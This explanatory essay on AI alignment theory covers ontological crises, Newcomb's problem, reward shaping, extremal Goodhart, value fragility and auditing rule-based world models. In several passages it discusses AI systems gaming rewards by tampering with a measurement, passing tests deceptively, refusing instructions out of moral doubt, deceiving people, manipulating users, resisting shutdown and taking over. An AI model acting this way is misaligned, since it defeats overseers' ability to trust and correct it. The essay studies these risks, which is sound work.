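A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent's picture of the world improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It may now predict thermometer readings better, but it no longer has a definition of success. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, after the agent's ontology, the kinds of things that exist in its model. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* compares it to a believer's loss of faith, which can make goals based on that faith pointless.

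One way around the problem is to define goals by what the agent perceives, such as the number in a reward channel, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate a reward signal that only stands in for those effects. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard instead proposes writing specifications that will pick out the right objects in whatever model the agent learns, which requires some assumptions about the environment in advance.

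De Blanc's method translates the old goal into the new model. A map gives each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find the map, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models correspond as closely as possible. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get nearly the same answer as by predicting directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

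De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It assigns utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten searches matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent still goes to the right end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2, 3, the new ones would have been about 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3.

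This result seems right, but whether it is depends on the original goal. In the old corridor, "stand at the right end" and "stand in the fourth cell from the left" meant the same place. Two agents with these goals would have behaved identically as long as they believed the corridor had four cells. In the five-cell corridor they go to different places, even though they make all the same predictions about it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

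The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats such crises as extreme cases of a more common phenomenon, which he calls *model splintering*. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of a system that gets its reward from labeled pictures. Smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, and unsmiling people have "sad". The faces and words always match, so the system doesn't need to tell them apart. Once it learns to change the words, its goal could refer to either the faces or the words. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to situations like this, where features that used to match no longer do. In Armstrong's benchmark, the system has to notice this change and produce several possible versions of its original goal. Human feedback could then help choose between them.

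A concept can have one natural successor or several. According to Armstrong, the everyday idea of temperature has two: the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy, and how hot or cold a day feels. He thinks no theory shows that extrapolating human values must succeed or that it must fail.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables account for everything that links the two sets. Alice can be sure that her variables can be computed from Bob's, whatever his are, if and only if hers can be worked out from either set of observations alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because we can work it out from any large enough region of the gas.

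The proof runs in both directions:

- Suppose that each region reveals the temperature. Then the temperature is something the two regions have in common. Bob's variables account for everything they have in common, so they must fix the temperature.
- Suppose that Alice's variable is computable from anything Bob might use. Bob could use the complete state of one region as his hidden variable, since that trivially accounts for its link with the other. So Alice's variable must be computable from that region alone and, by the same argument, from the other region alone.

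An approximate version of the theorem also holds. De Blanc's temperature goal can therefore carry over to a new model of physics if the region is in equilibrium and the model meets these conditions, although the theorem does not provide the translation. The theorem gives no such assurance for a goal about whether programs suffer. If theories of consciousness differ on whether a program suffers but agree on all its outputs, the outputs cannot settle the question, so another agent's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the program's suffering.

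### Newcomb's problem

Agents with the same forecasts and goals can use different decision rules. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A participant may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor examined the participant and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the participant to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

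| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* ranks options by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent takes them, which is the formula for EU(a) above:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

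An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box. *Causal decision theory* ranks options by what they cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the choice cannot affect them. If q is the participant's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

The causal and evidential reasoners both believe that someone who takes both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty. The causal reasoner takes both anyway, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill the opaque box. The two decision rules conflict even with a poor predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that an evidential reasoner takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

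The equal-choice condition fails here even if both agents are causal reasoners, because their rule uses beliefs about causes as well as the probabilities P(o | a). Suppose two people expect the same rate of cancer among smokers, but one believes that smoking causes cancer and the other believes that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. If both enjoy smoking and reason causally, only the one who believes in the lesion will smoke. If both reason evidentially and have no other evidence of whether they have the lesion, they will make the same choice. So whether a disputed assumption affects a system's choices can depend on its decision rule.

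Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right. People who take one box point out that they end up richer on average. Neal defends taking both by imagining a real predictor, which in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians might rely on church membership, library records or bowling scores. He thinks that a participant who learned exactly which facts had produced the prediction would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the facts are, he argues, taking both should also be best for someone who doesn't know them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of argument because a participant's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until they learn the facts, so learning them may change which choice is right. Neal replies that in the lesion case, an evidential reasoner would apparently pay to find out whether the lesion is present and then smoke whatever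 the result, which he considers clearly irrational.

An overseer can find out which rule a system follows without settling this debate. Newcomb's problem is less far-fetched for software than for people. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer and run the copy faster in the same artificial surroundings to predict the original's choice perfectly. Neal doubts we can assume that the right choice is the same for an AI as for a human.

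### Not knowing whether one is in a simulation

Neal argues that a nearly perfect prediction of a human being would require a detailed simulation of that person's thoughts. If functionalism is true, the simulated person is conscious and has the same kind of experiences as the real one. A participant who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell which of the two they are. For the real participant, taking one box loses $1,000. For the simulated one, it causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. With equal chances of being either, the expected gain from taking one box is

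½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so a causal reasoner now takes one box. This assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to have the money, which Neal finds natural because their thoughts are nearly identical.

A causal reasoner does better taking one box whenever the chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001, so the odds don't need to be even. But if simulations feel nothing, participants can tell from their own experience that they are real, and the causal reasoner goes back to taking both boxes. An evidential reasoner takes one box either way. In the helpline example, the disagreement about consciousness mattered because the agent cared about suffering, but here it changes the causal reasoner's choice even if that agent cares only about money.

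An agent might also suspect that its whole world is a simulation. Suppose it would see exactly the same things in the simulation as in an ordinary world. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Every observation is equally likely under these two, so the agent keeps the probability it started with, its *prior*, however much it observes.

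That prior can still determine what the agent does. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 9. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is in a simulation whose operators will reward plan B with an extra 1 million. This raises B's expected value from 9 to 19, so the agent switches to B. Its forecasts of events inside its world still match those of an agent that has never considered simulations. Experimenters can more easily study a related belief, a language model's belief that someone is testing it.

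The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers this a potential risk from very capable systems. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field called *metacosmology*, which would study what simple laws of nature could produce intelligent life, what those beings would want and what resources they would have. This would give a picture of who might be running simulations. How far such simulators might influence a superintelligent AI's actions would depend on how much the AI knows about the subject. Kosoy suggests that designers might use the same knowledge to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses from the start, but thinks this could be very difficult. One likely difficulty is that the hypotheses inside a learned model aren't labeled, and a description of a simulated world may differ from a description of an ordinary one only in parts that never affect an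 observation.

Excluding every simulation hypothesis could also make an agent worse off. A causal reasoner with such a prior would take both boxes even if the predictor really ran simulations. The predictor would foresee this, so the agent would get $1,000 instead of $1 million. Kosoy also mentions committing in advance not to give in to blackmail from possible simulators, which changes how the agent acts on the hypothesis without changing the probability the agent assigns to it.

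### Whether such beliefs are idle

Some people think that if two views agree on every observation, arguing about which is true is a waste of time. AI researcher Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) comes close to this view. It criticizes the claim that a conventional computer could never be conscious however it behaved, and warns against offering theories of consciousness as answers to illusory metaphysical problems.

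The equal-choice condition shows when this attitude is safe. If an agent's utilities refer only to observations, and its decision rule uses only its forecasts of them, then a belief that does not change the forecasts cannot change its choices. The helpline agent does not fit this description, so its view of consciousness can affect its choices. Even a belief about the continuum hypothesis can affect behavior. If two systems disagree about the hypothesis and both aim to report what they believe, they will print different answers when someone asks whether it is true.

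The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane largely accepts that these disputes are not really about facts, but he concludes that the practical question of which concepts to use remains. *Intuition and Observation*, which he wrote with Ash, starts from the parallel postulate of geometry. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, so within pure mathematics there is no further question of whether it is really true. Ash and Clarke-Doane suggest that the same goes for the axiom of choice, rival systems of logic and moral theories, each of which is true of its own subject.

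This view is hardest to accept for concrete statements, because a consistent theory can still be wrong about what a program does. Given this difficulty, Ash and Clarke-Doane list how far to extend their view as one of their unsolved problems.

Their argument about ethics concerns cases such as killing one person to save five. We ought to do this in the utilitarian sense of "ought", but not in the sense used in an ethics of strict duties. Asking which sense we ought to use doesn't help, because each sense implies that we ought to use it. So even a complete list of the facts, including the moral ones, does not settle what to do.

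Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, presses the point against the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that we know many moral truths that do not depend on our minds. Suppose we know that we ought to kill the one. There is also a slightly different property, "ought-twin", and we ought-twin not to kill the one. We still have to decide which of the two to follow. Clarke-Doane considers four replies:

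- *People can know what they ought to do without feeling moved to do it.* This is about motivation, and the problem is about deliberation.
- *"Ought" marks a more natural division in the world than "ought-twin" does.* If naturalness is not itself a matter of value, it has no bearing on what to do. If it is, it has a twin of its own, and the problem returns.
- *Properties such as ought-twin do not exist.* We could still ask whether to be guided by the one that does.
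- *Knowing what we ought to do simply is settling what to do.* If settling is a kind of fact, it has a twin too. If it is a commitment, then the commitment closes the question, and the knowledge does not.

The last reply matters most. If someone thinks that a sincere belief about what one ought to do already includes a commitment to do it, they will see nothing left to decide. Clarke-Doane can answer that this view gives up the idea that knowing moral facts settles what to do. We may not need to know those facts to make a decision, either. To decide to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but perhaps not that helping would be good.

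Whichever side is right about people, a program can have one component that labels actions as obligatory and another that selects actions, and the labels have no effect until a programmer or a training process connects the two. Two systems can agree on which actions utilitarianism requires and which an ethics of duty requires, yet act differently because one selects actions using the utilitarian labels and the other using the duty labels. An auditor with a complete and accurate list of a system's beliefs, including its ethical beliefs, would still have to find out which of them the system uses to select actions.

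## Estimating how much a difference in values costs

If an AI system and its overseer want different things, the overseer can measure the effect of this difference as *regret*, which is how much worse the system's choice is than the best available option, judged by the overseer's values. Regret can be zero when two sets of values look quite different, and very large when they look almost the same.

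### Differences that cost nothing

Doubling all of an agent's utilities and adding 5 leaves its choices unchanged. A less obvious change with the same effect comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In the standard model, the program takes an action a in a *state* s, moves to a next state s′, and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *return* is the total of these discounted rewards, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected return.

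Designers often add bonuses to guide a program toward a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Almost all of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the return after T steps has changed by only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the γᵀΦ(s_T) term shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

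Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and can reach a customer either over a bridge or by a rough road that damages the parcel. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 at the depot, 5 at the bridge and 0 at the customer, where the task ends.

| Move | Original reward | Reward with potentials |
|---|---|---|
| depot to bridge | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| bridge to customer | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
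| depot to customer by rough road | 8 | 8 + 0 − 2 = 6 |
| bridge back to depot | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |

With the original rewards, the bridge route returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the rough road returns 8. With the potentials, the bridge route returns 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the rough road returns 6. Both returns fall by 2, the depot's potential, so the robot still takes the bridge.

Suppose the designer had instead given a bonus of 2.5 for each trip from the depot to the bridge and no penalty for going back. Delivering over the bridge would return 11.5, but shuttling back and forth forever would return 2.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 13.2, so the robot would never deliver the parcel. In the 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle failed in a similar way. Its trainers rewarded progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced such failures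 to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, potential-based bonuses are the only ones for moving between states that are safe in every environment.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero wherever the task ends. If the customer's potential were 20 instead of zero, the rough road would return 24 and the bridge route 23.2, because the robot would collect the 20 sooner by the rough road. The same paper notes that the choice of potential affects how fast a program learns. Two robots with equivalent rewards can therefore behave differently until both have finished learning.

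An auditor who compared the robots' internal estimates would also find that they differ. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the estimated value of each action differs by exactly the potential of the state in which the robot takes it. This difference does not show that the robots have different goals.

### Rewards that agree in only some environments

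In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied programs that infer a reward function from data, such as an expert's behavior. Several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, however much data there is. This is harmless for a given use if all of those functions give the same result.

Some reward functions are equivalent only in a particular environment. Suppose an action leads to a good or bad result with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for the good result and 0 for the bad one, and another gives 5 for both. The action's expected reward is 5 under both functions, so a safe alternative with a reward of 7 is the better choice. If the chance of the good result rises to 90%, the action's expected reward rises to 9 under the first function but stays at 5 under the second, so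 the action becomes the better choice under the first function only. Potential shaping is safer because it preserves optimal policies however the probabilities change.

Two reward functions have the same optimal policies in an environment if the same actions are best in each state under both. How bad the other actions are can differ completely between the two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies, including potential shaping.

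This matters when a program learns values by watching an expert. Suppose a driver assigns a value of 10 to arriving, 0 to waiting and −1,000 to crashing. On roads with no risk of a crash, this driver would always choose to drive, and so would one who assigned −1 to crashing, so a program that watched could learn either set of values. If ice then raises the chance of a crash to 5%, the expected value of driving is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 under the first set and 9.5 − 0.05 = 9.45 under the second. A program with the second set would drive rather than wait, and its regret under the first set would be 40.5. An overseer who has seen a system make only good choices should therefore check what values it assigns to the outcomes it has been avoiding.

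### A bound for small differences

Differences in values do little harm if they are small for every outcome. Suppose the overseer and the system make the same forecasts, and their utility functions, u and v respectively, differ by at most ε on each outcome. Let EU(a) and EV(a) be the expected utility of option a according to u and v. These also differ by at most ε, because both are averages over outcomes with the same weights.

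Let b be the best option according to u, and let a be the option the system chooses because v ranks it highest. Then

EU(b) ≤ EV(b) + ε ≤ EV(a) + ε ≤ EU(a) + 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because u and v are close, and the middle one holds because the system prefers a. So the system's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The regret can be exactly 2ε. If u(a) = 8, u(b) = 10, and v(a) = v(b) = 9, then ε is 1 and the system may choose a, with a regret of 2.

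The bound is informative only if both utility functions are on the same scale. If v is 100 times u, they lead to the same choices even though their values differ enormously. Errors also add up over time. If two reward functions differ by at most ε at every step, then with discount factor γ the returns differ by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so the regret can reach 2ε/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, that is 200ε.

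The proof uses only how far v underrates b and how far it overrates a. Overrating is the more dangerous error because the system searches for the option v rates highest, and an option may rank highest only because v overrates it.

### More optimization, more loss

The bound fails if the two utility functions are only known to agree on familiar outcomes. Suppose a program decides how much fertilizer to use on a farm. It measures success by the harvest, so it values x units of fertilizer at x. The owner also cares about the river, where the damage grows with the square of the amount, so x units are worth x − x²/100 to the owner. Farmers have never used more than 10 units. In that range the two measures differ by at most 1, so the bound limits regret to 2. But if the program gains access to more fertilizer, it will use all of it.

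| Most fertilizer the program can use | Value to the owner | Best possible for the owner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 200 | −200 | 25 | 225 |
| 1,000 | −9,000 | 25 | 9,025 |

At first, giving the program more power makes the owner better off. An owner who judged the program by results up to 50 units would conclude that its values were fine and that it should have more fertilizer.

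Searching harder among the same options can have a similar effect. Suppose the program and the owner agree on the value of every farming plan except one in a million, which tampers with the scale that weighs the harvest. Ordinary plans are worth between 0 and 10. The program values the tampering plan at 100, and the owner values it at −1,000. Their values differ by about 0.001 on average across all plans, and an auditor who checked 10,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of missing the problem. If the program picks the plan it rates highest from 1,000 random ones, it will tamper with the scale about 0.1% of the time, but if it picks from 10 million, it will almost certainly tamper.

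Alignment researchers call this pattern *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them for control. One remedy is to optimize less. If the program picked at random from the 1% of plans it rated highest, it would choose the tampering plan about once in 10,000 times. If ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the owner would lose about 0.15 on average, compared with about 1,010 under an exhaustive search.

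### Different ends, same means

Two agents can also behave alike because their different goals require the same first steps. Suppose one investment program is designed to buy as many malaria nets as possible after ten years, and another to build the largest possible cathedral after the same period. Both need money, so they make the same trades for ten years, and an auditor would see a difference only when they spent it.

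In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) describes a similar possibility as part of the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. An AI that only wants to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm society. Grace also gives an example of compatible goals that still lead to conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but they are rivals if both projects need the same limited energy.

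Good behavior is weak evidence of shared values when a system with other values would probably behave well too. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system shares the overseer's values. A system that shares them is certain to pass a test, and one that doesn't will still pass 95% of the time because passing serves its own goals. If the system passes, the probability that it shares the overseer's values rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.475), or about 51%. Repeating the test adds little if the system's reason for passing stays the same. If passing instead conflicted with the goals of a system with other values, so that such a system would pass only 10% of the time, one pass would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%.

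Even the most dangerous behavior may not reveal which goals an AI has. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses AIs that care about the far future and could easily take over the world. Carlsmith notes that, by the standard argument for expecting takeover, such an AI would take over whether its long-term goals were perfect or flawed, since it could achieve more with the world's resources in either case. Carlsmith therefore puts less weight on an AI's long-term goals than on whether it refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. The values behind these refusals don't have to match human values exactly, as long as the AI refuses in the situations it actually meets.

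This approach has a known weakness. If a system strongly wants some outcome and has many ways to reach it, it may respond to a ban on some of them by using a similar one that the rules do not cover. Carlsmith accepts this concern and suggests also limiting the system's harmful options.

### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagined minds with nearly all human values but one. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might spend eternity enjoying an illusion. A mind that did not value conscious experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky claimed that several different omissions would each be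 enough to eliminate almost all value, not that every error would be this bad.

Grace replies that these examples involve losing one part of human value completely, so we can't learn much from them about small errors. Suppose, for example, that we can divide 100 units of resources, with x units going to pleasant experiences and y units to new ones, and that the result is worth √(xy) because each is worthless without the other.

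| What the system maximizes | How it divides the resources | Value to us |
|---|---|---|
| √(xy), our own measure | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| x⁰·⁶y⁰·⁴, with slightly wrong weights | 60 and 40 | about 49 |
| x, with novelty left out | 100 and 0 | 0 |

Getting the weights slightly wrong loses 2% of the value, while leaving out novelty loses all of it. Both sides could accept this model, but they disagree about which kind of error AI training is likely to produce.

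Grace expects small errors and compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Similarly, someone who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of human data might not. Grace adds that people's values differ from one another, so an AI's values could differ from ours by a similar amount without making the future worse than other people would. Nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values need to be.

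Others answer that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that a face detector rates highest, which often doesn't look like a face. A powerful optimizer does something more like the second. Defenders of the comparison say it was only meant to show that learned models don't leave out important features. Both points can be true, because a model can include every important feature and still greatly overrate a few strange cases, like the farming plan that tampers with the scale.

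Another reply is that a system might correct its own errors. *fragility of value vs llms*, a LessWrong discussion, considers a system whose goal is to do what people want. Such a system would have a reason to improve its understanding of human values. But its first guess at those values must be good enough that it doesn't kill us while it is still learning, and that it understands that we want it to be honest and want to be able to shut it down.

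If Yudkowsky is right, an overseer should first look for things people value that the system ignores. Grace's reply supports the same priority, because small errors in how much weight the system gives each value do little harm by comparison. If systems can correct their own errors, the most urgent disagreements are about assumptions that would prevent correction, such as the assumption that the system's current understanding of human values is complete.

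### Whether people's values are fragile to one another

The argument for fragility applies between people as well as between people and AIs, as Carlsmith discusses in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss or pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky thinks would lack almost everything of value. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure might define perfect pleasure slightly differently. If each values only their own version, each would consider the other's ideal future worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that slightly changes their values.

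Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than a worthless one. Still, anyone who believes that small differences in values are disastrous between people and AIs but harmless between people needs a reason for treating the cases differently. One possible reason is that people would agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended.

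Much of the danger in these examples comes from giving one agent complete control and imagining that it optimizes as hard as it can. Human societies have never depended on everyone having the same values, and they use checks and balances to keep anyone from gaining absolute power. On this view, we should worry first about disagreements with the agents that are gaining the most power. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power is not enough by itself, because people may still end up with nothing if many AIs share power and none of them cares about people.

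### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on theory

People often agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. For example, judges with different theories of free speech can agree that a particular protest was lawful without settling which theory is right.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, explains that moral theories agree in ordinary situations because they have to fit the same everyday judgments, such as that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. In extreme situations they diverge, like train lines that share a track through the city before heading to different suburbs. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree that hospitals should relieve pain.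 But given complete control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with happy beings, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

When an AI handles routine requests, its overseer may only need to agree with it about particular cases. That agreement becomes a less reliable guide as the AI meets situations for which there are no settled judgments, just as the farm program's measure of success failed outside the familiar range. The theories behind an AI's judgments therefore matter most where its work is newest and its decisions are hardest to reverse.

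### When a system doubts that it should be aligned

The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that an AI which is good at philosophy may be unable to be fully aligned with people. The argument concerns *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are objectively true:

1. To do alignment research well, an AI has to understand the nature of values.
2. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so an AI that understands the subject should be uncertain.
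3. On some of the views it should take seriously, following human values could be wrong. If there are objective moral truths, they may conflict with what people want. If an agent's real values are those it would reach after long reflection, the AI's may differ from ours.
4. So the AI cannot be certain that it should do what people want.

As in the helpline example, a small doubt can change a decision when the stakes are high. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that following an instruction is right, which would be worth 1, and 5% sure that it is seriously wrong, which would be worth −30. The expected value of following it is 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so an AI that decides by expected value refuses.

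Dai worries most about how training will affect this doubt. It might teach the AI to deny that objective moral truths exist, because that view conflicts least with serving people. It might teach the AI to profess uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values, or to hide its conclusions. Such an AI would appear well aligned, but people could not rely on its philosophical research. Dai describes the argument as recent and is unsure how much weight to give it.

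The argument assumes a system whose philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. A commenter suggested separating the two, with some systems researching philosophy and others acting on behalf of people. Clarke-Doane's argument about "ought" also suggests that a system's belief about what is right does not have to settle what it does. But beliefs and motives may not stay separate in a single system that can reflect on its own rules. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that starts out committed to honesty but decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and begins to deceive people.

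If Dai is right, the first thing to find out is what a system would do if it came to believe that people were morally mistaken. That question is also hard for people who want AI to follow human values. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead.

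### How human-like an AI's philosophy must be

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, treats philosophy as a way of deciding how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. AIs will often have to make these decisions without us. Even if there is no objectively correct answer, people may care a great deal about getting an answer they would accept after careful thought. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ability to reason this way from its disposition to do so. Very capable AIs will probably have the ability, so the disposition is the greater concern. It is hard to train because philosophy has no experiments that show when an answer is wrong.

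Carlsmith thinks an AI's concepts don't need to be perfect, as long as they hold up under the amount of optimization the AI applies to them. An AI that avoids dishonest actions puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to make the world as honest as possible. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize the most obviously dangerous actions, such as killing people or escaping human control. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and many of these do little lasting harm.

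Some questions can therefore wait, even though mistakes on them could be disastrous if they became permanent. Carlsmith would first build AIs that reliably follow instructions and do not try to escape control, and later use their help with questions such as how to govern the settlement of space.

Manipulation is more urgent. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An advanced AI may be able to predict how a person will respond to each thing it could say, which no human adviser can do. Often it won't be able to ask people where the line is, because the situation is too complicated to explain or there is too little time. Asking can itself be manipulative if the AI knows that the person will say yes to one wording and no to another. Carlsmith finds it plausible that most of the advanced AIs people work with, including on alignment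 research, will be able to manipulate them, so people can't wait for help from such AIs to solve this problem.

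## Auditing a world model written as explicit rules

Some AI systems plan with a world model written as explicit rules. When the rules change, software can sometimes work out every effect on the conclusions that matter. This takes minutes for simple rule languages, even with hundreds of thousands of terms, but no program can do it in all cases for richer languages.

### Four rules for a pharmacy

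*Description logics* are languages for writing rules about categories and how they relate. Medicine and engineering use them for large shared vocabularies. Computer scientists also call such a rule set an ontology. Here are four rules for an assistant that fills orders in a hospital pharmacy:

1. Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin (all amoxicillin is penicillin)
2. Penicillin ⊑ Antibiotic (all penicillin is an antibiotic)
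3. PenicillinAllergy ≡ Allergy ⊓ ∃trigger.Penicillin (a penicillin allergy is an allergy that some penicillin triggers)
4. ReviewCase ≡ Patient ⊓ ∃has.PenicillinAllergy (a review case is a patient who has a penicillin allergy)

Together, the rules imply that a patient with an amoxicillin allergy is a review case. The assistant sends review cases to a pharmacist and fills all other orders itself. The rules are written in EL, a lightweight description logic that has "and" and "some" but lacks "not", "or" and "only".

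Two such assistants could add different rules about what an allergy is, one saying that every allergy is a disposition and the other that every allergy is a process. Neither rule changes which patients are review cases.

### The audit in steps

An auditor can compare an old and a new rule set as follows:

1. Choose the *signature*, the list of terms that the system's decisions depend on.
2. Compute which conclusions in those terms follow from only one of the two rule sets.
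3. Inspect a *witness*, a specific example, for each difference.
4. Repeat the comparison for combinations of changes.

In the pharmacy, the signature consists of "patient", "has", "allergy", "trigger", "review case" and the two drugs in stock, amoxicillin and cefalexin. Programmers propose two changes. Change A adds that penicillins and cefalexin are beta-lactams, a family of related antibiotics. Change B rewrites rule 3 so that the trigger can be any beta-lactam.

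| Change | Conclusion lost | Conclusion gained |
|---|---|---|
| A only | none | none |
| B only | patients allergic to amoxicillin are review cases | none |
| A and B | none | patients allergic to cefalexin are review cases |

Change B is dangerous by itself because no rule connects amoxicillin with beta-lactams, so the assistant would fill amoxicillin orders for patients who are allergic to it. Adding change A restores the old conclusion and produces a new one, which a pharmacist can then judge right or wrong. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the new conclusion because it depends on both. Assumptions about consciousness that are harmless separately can be harmful together for the same reason.

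The first step involves more judgment than the others. Adding terms to the signature can reveal differences but cannot hide any. If the auditor had left out cefalexin, changes A and B together would have appeared to have no effect.

The auditor must also decide which kinds of conclusion to compare. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, the old rules include "every human eats something" and "everything vegetarian is healthy". The new rules add that every human eats some food, and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. In EL, these additions produce no new conclusions in the old terms. In a language with "only", they also imply that a human who eats only plants eats something healthy.

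Queries over data can reveal further differences. Take the rule that every recall is caused by some defect, and a signature that contains "recall" and "defect" but not "cause". EL cannot express the link between recalls and defects without the missing term. But if the data contain a recall, the answer to the query "is there a defect?" is yes with the rule and undetermined without it. An auditor should therefore compare answers to the kinds of query that the system runs in practice.

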